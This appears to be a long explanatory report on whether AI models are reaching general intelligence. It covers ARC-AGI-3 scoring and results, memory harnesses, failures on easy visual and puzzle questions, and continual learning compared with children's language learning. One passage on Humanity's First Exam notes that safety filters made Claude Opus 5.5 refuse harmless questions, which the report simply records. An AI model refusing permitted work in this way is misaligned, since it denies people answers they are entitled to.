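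The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to avoid anything that resembled an existing game. They also tested for novelty by comparing the lengths of programs that could win the games. If one program could win two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, if two games each needed 400 lines of code, the designers would consider them too similar if a single program of 400 lines or fewer could win both. The method is similar to Chollet's formula, but it uses real programs instead of the shortest possible ones. It compares ARC Prize's games only with each other, so it can't detect a resemblance to some other game in a model's training data.

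ARC Prize published 25 of the games. It uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder and have different mechanics. ARC Prize does not rank models by their scores on the public games, and it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

### Counting actions

A player who understands a game quickly should waste few moves, so ARC-AGI-3 scores players on action efficiency. ARC Prize calculates the score for each completed level as

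level score = (h/a)², up to a maximum of 1.15,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model took. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. Later levels count for more: level 2 has twice the weight of level 1, level 3 has three times the weight, and so on. Here is how a model might do on a simplified game with five levels:

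| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 2 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The model gets 6.28 points out of 15, or 42%. A player that doesn't finish the last level can't score more than 10 out of 15, however quickly it finishes the others. The overall result is the average across all games, and no game can count for more than 100%.

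ARC Prize has changed the human baseline once. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Since 14 April 2026, it has been the median player among those who completed the level, or the third-best if four did, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). On the same day, ARC Prize raised the maximum level score from 1.00 to 1.15 so that one slow level would no longer rule out a perfect result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* puts the combined effect of these changes at about half a percentage point, which is far too little to explain the later results.

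The launch publicity contrasted games that people could solve 100% of the time with AI scores below 1%. In *momom2's Shortform*, a commenter who had read the whole paper called this "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its statistics to get an impressive result. The two numbers do measure different things. "100%" means that at least two testers finished each game, though many others failed. On the public games, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's figures. The baseline for each level also excludes anyone who failed it, so it represents the more capable players.

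The gap was still real. ARC Prize stops a model on a level once it has taken five times the human median number of actions. A model that finished every level just within that limit would still score 4%, so scores below 1% show that the models of March 2026 completed very little.

### From under 1% to 100%

These are the scores of some leading models on the semi-private games:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | Harness |
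|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Not stated, probably Provider Adapter |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize does not name the harness for GPT-6.2's result, but it was probably the Provider Adapter, because ARC Prize's list shows GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches its score with that harness. By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%.

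ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs and describes ways the models failed in the spring. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 identified that one action turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but never worked out that it should turn the bucket first to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for the arcade game Breakout. Opus also won the first level of another game with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, kept that idea in the second level, and never recovered.

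GPT-5.6 Sol became the first leading model to complete a whole game in a verified run, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported in July. Opus 5 then completed five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Many smaller models score below 10% on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on the games, and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8%. If solving the grid puzzles showed a broad ability to handle unfamiliar rules, smaller models should have done better on the games. Either practice on similar puzzles explains much of their success, or the puzzles don't test exploring and remembering.

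### Memory between moves

The large difference between Astra's two scores comes from how much it could remember. A model normally writes private reasoning before it replies. The Standard harness discards that reasoning after each move and keeps only the model's notes. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and shortens long conversations so that the model can reuse its earlier work.

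OpenAI had complained about the original set-up before Astra came out. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and shorten its history. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that a harness built specifically for the test was not allowed, but general settings available to every customer were fair. This rule is sensible because the settings contain no information about the games. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, but it still thinks a future AGI should be able to win using only its own notes.

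ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort, including these:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out that news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models used different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Constantin also notes that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

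The headline is overstated, though. Sol reached only 38.3% with similar memory settings, on easier games, so most of the gap between that score and Astra's 99.9% must have come from the model. Astra's 62.7% was also twice what Opus 5 had scored with notes alone. Memory improved Astra's score so much because the model had worked out useful things to store.

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, Astra did more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness could preserve.

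### Could the models see the games?

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) argues that most failures occur because a model may receive a maze as 4,096 numbers, while a person sees it as a picture. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received the first level of the game ls20 as numbers, it took 200 to 300 actions and failed. It needed only 12 to 24 actions when it received the same grid as a picture, and six when it also had a description of the layout and could write code. The human baseline is about ten actions. Banwait ran each version once, on one level, so these results are not a reliable measurement.

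Other evidence suggests that good vision isn't essential. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level from grids written as text, without any screenshots. Strands Agents makes the software used in the test and doesn't say whether the games were public or private. ARC Prize's launch paper describes an even clearer case, in which a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on one public game from 0% to 97.1% without changing the numerical input. Opus could evidently read the grids well enough to win when it had a suitable strategy. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

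Banwait also built an agent that analyses the grid with ordinary code before a small open model decides what to do. With its written description of the layout switched off, the agent completed 143 of 183 public levels. The full agent scored 16.53% on the competition's hidden games. Those games are harder, and the competition allows nine hours on a single graphics chip, so the drop has several possible causes. The gap is still a good reason not to treat success on the public games as success on the test.

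### Practice on similar games

Developers could have trained their models on thousands of invented games like those in ARC-AGI-3, as they could have with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize tries to rank only systems that developers have not specially prepared for the test, but it has to rely on what developers disclose. It has not reported whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The leading companies all reached very high scores within about ten weeks of each other, which could mean that their models had all become more capable or that the companies had all started training them on similar games.

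The private games give some protection against narrow practice, because their mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. Astra also does well on hidden-rule games that look quite different. In DiG-bench, released in August 2026, a player sees short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and must work out the rules. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra, in a basic harness, won 19 of its 21 public games at maximum reasoning effort but only 11 at medium effort.

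These results make it unlikely that Astra merely memorised the kinds of game that ARC Prize makes, but they don't rule out extensive practice at the broader skill of exploring small rule-based worlds. Such practice may have produced a real and fairly general ability, but that ability would earn less credit under Chollet's formula.

### Working out how a game works

An efficient player needs a mental model of the game, a set of ideas about what each action will do. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, also called Schema, that makes an AI agent write these ideas down as a program. It works in a loop:

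1. The agent writes a program that predicts the next frame of the game for each action.
2. The harness replays every past move and reports any prediction that was wrong.
3. The agent searches for a plan inside the program, which costs no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as something unexpected happens.

On the public games, Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score from 58.7% in its usual coding software to 99.2%. The researchers then removed parts of the harness and retested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest of those games. It scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when it described the game in prose instead of code, and 52.4% without the check that stops a failing plan. In one level of ls20, the agent without that check wrongly treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 moves after the first sign of trouble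 and ran out of energy.

More capable models seem to need less of this help. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four versions of an agent on the public games. One version kept a written description of each game. The others had to maintain a working program that simulated the game, and they differed in how much they had to simplify and check it. Switching to a better model often raised the score more than changing the version of the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, at maximum effort, completed every level with only a written description and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Rodionov cautions that Sol came out after the public games, so it may have seen them in training.

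Astra built such models without a harness that specified how. ARC Prize found that it had invented a compact notation while playing. One of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Its notes also listed coordinates, the rules it had discovered and unfinished plans. Opus 5 had already turned some games into algebra in July, but ARC Prize considered Astra's notes unusually precise. Gary Marcus has since offered his own interpretation of them in the debate over scaling.

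The notes are some of the best evidence that Astra was adapting to the games. They contain facts about particular levels that it could only have learned by playing, and they helped it choose the right moves. They can't show how much of its ability to take such notes came from earlier practice.

### Fewer actions, more money

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline (the median player) on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

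The comparison does not account for what happens between moves. Astra can consider many possible plans before it moves without lowering its score. People can also think before they move, but few would do so as thoroughly for a game they are playing once.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Testers completed 42% of their attempts on the public games, so each completed game cost roughly $35, about a tenth of Astra's cost per game. Most of the $35 paid for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain used in a 90-minute session would cost about 0.6 cents as electricity.

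### A milestone, but not proof of AGI

ARC Prize had said in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched people's action efficiency on private games it was seeing for the first time. It acknowledges that Astra has done this on the semi-private games, and calls the result a major milestone. This was a significant concession, because in January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had written that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were still science fiction.

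ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person can. It had already said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules, few possible actions and a definite way to win. In ordinary life, the same action can have different results on different days, and people often have to decide for themselves what is worth achieving.

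In December 2024 Chollet suggested a different way to recognise AGI. He wrote that it will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate without a fixed goal. But most people would find those things hard too, so a model's failure at them would not show that there are still tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI.

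## Why do models that solve hard problems fail easy ones?

AI models can now prove new theorems, yet models from several companies fail when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Researchers call this uneven ability "jagged intelligence", and no single cause explains all of it. Models see less well than people do, make small mistakes that add up over long tasks, and sometimes answer a familiar question instead of the one they were asked. People are also poor judges of which tasks should be easy for a machine.

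Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. If success on one problem doesn't predict success on a similar one, a high score on even a very hard test is poor evidence of general ability. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

How much failing easy problems counts against a model depends on which problems it fails. A blind mathematician would fail every question about a picture, but we wouldn't doubt her reasoning because of it. We would have more reason to doubt it if she could solve a riddle but not the same riddle with one condition changed.

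### Right once, or right every time

The easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* form 136 families of four variants. In one family, each picture contains words in coloured letters, and the model has to name the colours of certain letters, such as the third letter of every word. Kelly and colleagues gave each question to 18 models, six times per model, and scored the results in two ways. A model's pass@k is its chance of being right at least once in k tries, and its pass^k is its chance of being right in all k. If c of n runs were correct, then

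pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six. Its score for one try is 5/6, or 83%. Of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, only five leave out the wrong one, so its pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs include at least three correct ones. The researchers score a family of four questions by multiplying their pass^4 scores, so a family of questions like this one would score about 1%.

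Estimates for single questions can be too low or too high, but the errors cancel out over many questions. If the model's true chance of answering correctly were five in six, it would get four in a row 48% of the time, so the 33% would be too low. The same model would sometimes get all six runs right by luck and score 100%, which would be too high.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
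|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (an older model) | 84.5% | 51.7% |

Opus trails Astra by less than seven points on one try but by 29 points on the stricter measure, which requires every answer in a family to be right. A small part of that gap comes from safety filters that blocked harmless questions. If those refusals had counted as correct, Opus would have scored about 67%.

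On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the others. This is evidence against a missing skill, because a model that couldn't identify colours would fail all four questions in a family about colour. But the errors aren't purely random, since different models often fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, while the other three questions caused few errors.

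The exam probably overstates everyday failures because of how the researchers screened the questions, and it can't show that models are less reliable than people. For each family, four people answered one of the questions without calculators or other tools, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The best models scored higher on one try, even though the researchers had already dropped families where fewer than three of the four people were right, which raised human accuracy from 80.3%.

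Someone who is right 90.8% of the time and makes mistakes at random would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes may be less random, but nobody gave people all four variants or asked them to repeat a question, so we have no human figure to compare with Astra's 92.4%.

### Easy for whom?

People and models did badly on different kinds of question. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest for people and among the hardest for models. Across 19 kinds of question, models tended to do worse where people did better (a correlation of −0.64). This pattern is clear, but the exact figure means little because the questions were all written to make models fail, and people and models did not answer the same set.

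Some of the human errors would seem absurd if a machine made them. When asked to list the capital letters in a sentence, three out of four people left one out or added one.

People tend to call a task easy if they can do it without noticing any effort. Counting mugs feels effortless because our visual system does most of the processing unconsciously, but a model doesn't have that advantage. This explains why the errors are surprising, but not how they happen. It also means that failing an "easy" question is no stronger evidence against a model's intelligence than failing one that people find hard, unless there is another reason to think the question tests something basic.

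### Most of the errors are in seeing

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Many answers were close, such as a count that was off by one, and the models repeatedly struggled with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Kelly and colleagues used Claude Fable 5.2 to classify the errors, although it was one of the models being tested. Gemini 4 Carbon also classified them and attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

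When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the stricter measure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for questions about mathematics and symbols, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for vision.

*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a much harder visual test with tasks that require looking back at a picture repeatedly. One task is to follow a tangled rope through its crossings and list the labelled points along it, and another is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photo. A program draws the shapes and records the right answer, then an image generator makes the drawing look realistic. The shapes are too irregular to describe fully in words, so a model can't look once, write a summary and work from that.

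Three people averaged 96.1% on the 85 pictures and took about half a minute on each. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to its highest setting made it almost a hundred times as expensive to run, but its score rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%. With no reasoning, it scored the same 2.4% when the researchers left out the picture.

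The models usually lost track of a path within the first step or two, and they undercounted more as the number of objects grew. Agents that could write and run their own image-processing code scored between 24.7% and 50.6%, but they often failed to detect the code's errors. In one maze, the code misclassified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and the agent accepted a route that ran through it. Zhang and colleagues observe that a glance at the agent's own marked-up picture would have exposed the mistake.

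All of these models are now out of date, and the exam from Kelly and colleagues gives some idea of how far their successors have improved. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 5.9% on ActiveVision, scored only 21.1% on the exam's vision families by the stricter measure, while Google's newer flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 69.9%. Part of that gain is due to the screening, which selected questions based on the failures of a set of models that included Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra (73.9%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (90.2%) is fairer, since both came out after the screening. Machine vision is improving quickly, but the exam's pictures are much simpler than ActiveVision's, so the newest models may still be unable to trace the rope.

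Weak vision is evidence against general intelligence under any definition that includes seeing, such as the ten-ability battery from Hendrycks and colleagues. But a wrong answer caused by weak vision is poor evidence of weak reasoning, because a model can miscount what it sees and then reason perfectly from that count. Some of the weaker results on ARC-AGI-3 were hard to interpret for the same reason.

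### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known claim that models fail at reasoning itself came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested early reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent was also present.

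The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, they also began to reason less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the instructions did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that carried over to harder cases.

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by an AI model, pointed out a serious mistake. The researchers had marked models wrong for not solving the river puzzle with six or more pairs, which is impossible when the boat holds three people. Lawsen also objected that long solutions to the disk puzzle might not fit within the models' output limits. A limit of 64,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) leaves room for a solution with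 about 12 disks. When Lawsen asked for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one, though there were few trials.

Output limits can't explain most of the Hanoi failures. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed before the towers reached nine disks, well within the limit, and suggested that they were stopping before they had to. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible river puzzles and the towers with more than 12 disks but kept their conclusions. They noted that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255.

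Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered, and the model still started to fail at about eight disks. On the river puzzle, it reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. With the larger boat, two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back, and the pattern can repeat. The smaller boat leaves far fewer safe moves. The critics were right about the river puzzle, but Apple's researchers were right that something other than output limits was stopping the models on Hanoi.

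Newer models have produced mixed results. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeeded at block-stacking tasks, apparently by splitting each one into smaller problems and solving them in turn. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles and still found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%. Doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

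*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on circuits of increasing depth, or number of sequential steps. Sol solved all ten problems at depth 15 and Opus solved six, but each solved only three out of 100 at depth 127. At one depth, accuracy rose from 1% to 88% when the models could run code.

Shojaee and colleagues reject tool use as a test of reasoning, comparing a model that uses tools to a student who wants to use software in a calculus exam. The objection is fair for the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can reproduce a memorized program that solves it. It is weaker for an unfamiliar problem, where the model first has to work out what the program should do.

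### Small errors that add up

Utsho and colleagues treat a sudden collapse in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching, because they expect real reasoning to get worse gradually, but their own arithmetic suggests another explanation. If a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve eight disks about 77% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks less than 2%. The model is just as accurate on each move, but it solves far fewer puzzles because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

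Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that real models' accuracy falls in a different way from what independent slips would predict. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how a model directs its attention build up as the text gets longer, until one is large enough to produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it simplifies to

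accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose a model is 98% accurate on a task of length 50:

| Length of task | Accuracy if slips are independent | Accuracy if errors build up (q = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 62% |
| 200 | 92% | 22% |
| 400 | 85% | 6% |

The model uses the same method throughout, even though the right-hand column looks like a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. The three models they used, two versions of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1, are now old. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini.

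Apple's researchers had tried to rule out random slips by making DeepSeek R1 always choose its most probable next token, but its accuracy still collapsed. This method removes the randomness in choosing tokens but not errors in the computation that ranks them, so the result is compatible with Raju and Netrapalli's explanation.

Slips of this kind are weak evidence about whether a model can reason. Someone who understands long multiplication will still make mistakes with 50-digit numbers. In a clear example from *Humanity's First Exam*, models, mostly small ones, worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer. But slips limit how much reasoning a model can do without checking its work, and they matter a great deal under definitions of general intelligence that require reliability, like Gary Marcus's.

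### Answering a familiar question

In about 8% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. These errors are more direct evidence about reasoning than the others, because the model had all the information it needed and the task was short. They resemble the failures on altered mathematics questions.

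A learned pattern can also produce correct answers for the wrong reason. Mitchell describes a neural network from 2018 that classified photos of skin lesions very accurately, but was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photo contained a ruler. Doctors' photos of malignant lesions often included one. The problem would not have shown up in the network's score until somebody tested it on photos without rulers.

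Familiarity may also explain an odd result from Apple's puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river puzzles are rarer on the web, so the model had probably seen fewer of them in training. They couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

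People also fall back on familiar answers. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty.

The best models now seem to make few of these errors. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the exam's mathematical and symbolic families by the stricter measure, and 88.9% on those testing reasoning and language. The second group has only 18 families, so 88.9% is equivalent to failing two, and the uncertainty range is about 72% to 100%.

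## Do models learn new skills as efficiently and lastingly as people?

People usually get better at a job by doing it. A language model can also improve during a conversation, but its weights (the adjustable values set in training) normally stay fixed after release, so it loses what it learned when the conversation ends unless its harness saves it. The best agents of 2026 learn unfamiliar games about as quickly as strong student players, but there is far less evidence about learning that lasts for weeks or months.

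### Three kinds of learning

AI researchers use the word "learning" for three processes that leave different things behind:

| Process | What changes | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's weights | The skill, in every copy, until later training overwrites it |
| Learning in context | Only the text the model is working with | Nothing, once that text is gone |
| External memory | Notes, code or other saved files | The files, which help only if the harness loads them again |

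Suppose an editor tells a model that her magazine writes the day before the month in dates. The model will follow the rule for the rest of that conversation, but not in a new one unless the harness saved a note and supplies it again. If a developer trained the model on enough of the magazine's articles, every copy could follow the rule without a note. Astra's efficient play in ARC-AGI-3 relied on context and notes.

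Continual learning means improving with experience over a long period without losing useful earlier abilities. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of connected work assignments, writes one step of it as

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e),

where θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the harness has saved, e for the new experience and U for the method of updating. In an agent with fixed weights, everything it learns has to go into s.

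### Trillions of words

The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated how many words people hear or read by the age of 20. Someone in talkative surroundings hears up to a million words a month, and a keen reader adds about ten million a year, which brings the total by age 20 to perhaps 400 million. Someone who hears little language and doesn't read might reach only 30 million.

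*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a pretraining collection of more than 32 trillion tokens, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes one of about 12.5 trillion. We can convert these to words at 1.3 tokens per word, the rate assumed in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026):

| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Person aged 20, low estimate | 30 million |
| Person aged 20, high estimate | 400 million |
| Motif 3 | About 10 trillion |
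| DeepSeek-V4 | About 25 trillion |

DeepSeek's text collection is roughly 60,000 to 800,000 times as large as the amount of language a 20-year-old has encountered. But language is only part of what a person receives. Frank points out that evolution may have given babies some knowledge of objects and other people, that children see and touch the things people talk about, and that adults simplify their speech and respond to what a child says. We therefore can't use the ratio to measure how much more efficiently people learn. Anything evolution supplied would also count as a prior in Chollet's formula.

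Researchers can compare models with children more closely by training the models on what children hear. *Baby Scale* (2026) used transcripts of videos recorded around children aged 6 to 36 months. With more of this data, the models improved acceptably at grammar but lagged on meaning and knowledge of the world. This is consistent with children learning much of the meaning by looking, but missing senses can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on computer-generated text did better on those tasks and couldn't see either.

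Children also seem to become better at learning as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children. In his model, the odds that a child says a particular word are proportional to

age^κ.

If κ were 1, a child 10% older would have 10% higher odds. Frank's estimates of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3, so the odds roughly triple between 20 and 22 months. Small language models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children had values around 1, so each extra word of data did not become more useful as training went on. This finding is mainly about pretraining, since larger models can pick up new words in context. But Frank notes that they usually need vastly more data than a child before they can do so.

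In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Joscha Bach, a researcher who helped popularise the idea of AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to consume the internet or use vast computing power for even the simplest query. Bach expects such a system to have read "far less than us" and to learn much better. This standard is higher than matching a person, and a system could do every job well without meeting it.

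An adult employee starts a job with decades of learning already done, and a released model starts with its pretraining. An employer cares more about how much further experience each one needs to learn the job than about how much it had before.

### A worker who never improves

Patel calls continual learning a "huge bottleneck". He used the biologist's slides to argue that nobody can prepare a worker for every small task, and he argues that people become more capable mostly through experience in their field. A system that doesn't learn on the job can do only what its developers prepared it for or what it can work out afresh each time, so in his view it isn't general, however skilled it was on the first day. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he adds that a machine that learned like a person would largely solve robotics, because people can learn to operate today's robots with very little training.

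The argument is convincing about jobs but less so about intelligence. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to learn a new job but still reason well about a new problem. Whether that person has general intelligence depends on how much weight the definition gives to storing new memories.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, goes further and argues that language models can't learn on the job, so no amount of scaling will remove the need for a new design, according to Patel's summary in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025). An agent with such a design would learn as it went along, as people and other animals do, without a separate training phase. Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The reasoning for this approach is that the world is far more complex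 than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant correction. Oak Lab is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, which would also address much of Bach's complaint about computation.

In a Dwarkesh Podcast reply to Sutton, Patel disagrees that language models are a dead end. He describes imitating text as reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, and says that imitation can help models learn from real results later. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which were not a dead end for civilisation even though they are not renewable. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors closer to Sutton's design.

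### Can other methods make up for fixed weights?

A long context lets a model use a lot of experience at once. DeepSeek-V4 can handle a million tokens, or about 770,000 words. By Frank's upper estimate, a person hears that many words in a little over three weeks. That context would hold the written record of many projects, but not of years in a busy office.

External memory can last much longer. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) reports that agents did better when they could reuse saved cases of real failures and repairs, with larger gains on more complex tasks. But a person or the agent has to decide what to save, and skills that are hard to put into words may be lost.

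Developers can also retrain their models often. Motif 3's training data ran to March 2026, and its technical report appeared in August. A delay of a few months may not matter for public knowledge, but retraining on public text won't teach a model how a particular company files its invoices.

The best economic reply, which Patel himself reported, is that developers can teach a model a skill once and copy it. If a model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn a skill, it still needs less practice per worker once more than 1,000 copies use that skill. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, "it's done". But copying makes up for slow learning only when many people need the same skill, and it doesn't improve a model by Chollet's measure.

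The practice that labs give their models might also teach the models how to learn. A reader's comment on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests testing whether models trained in more practice environments pick up new tasks faster after release, without further training. If they do, Patel's evidence that the labs are far from continual learning would instead be evidence of progress towards it.

### What the 2026 experiments found

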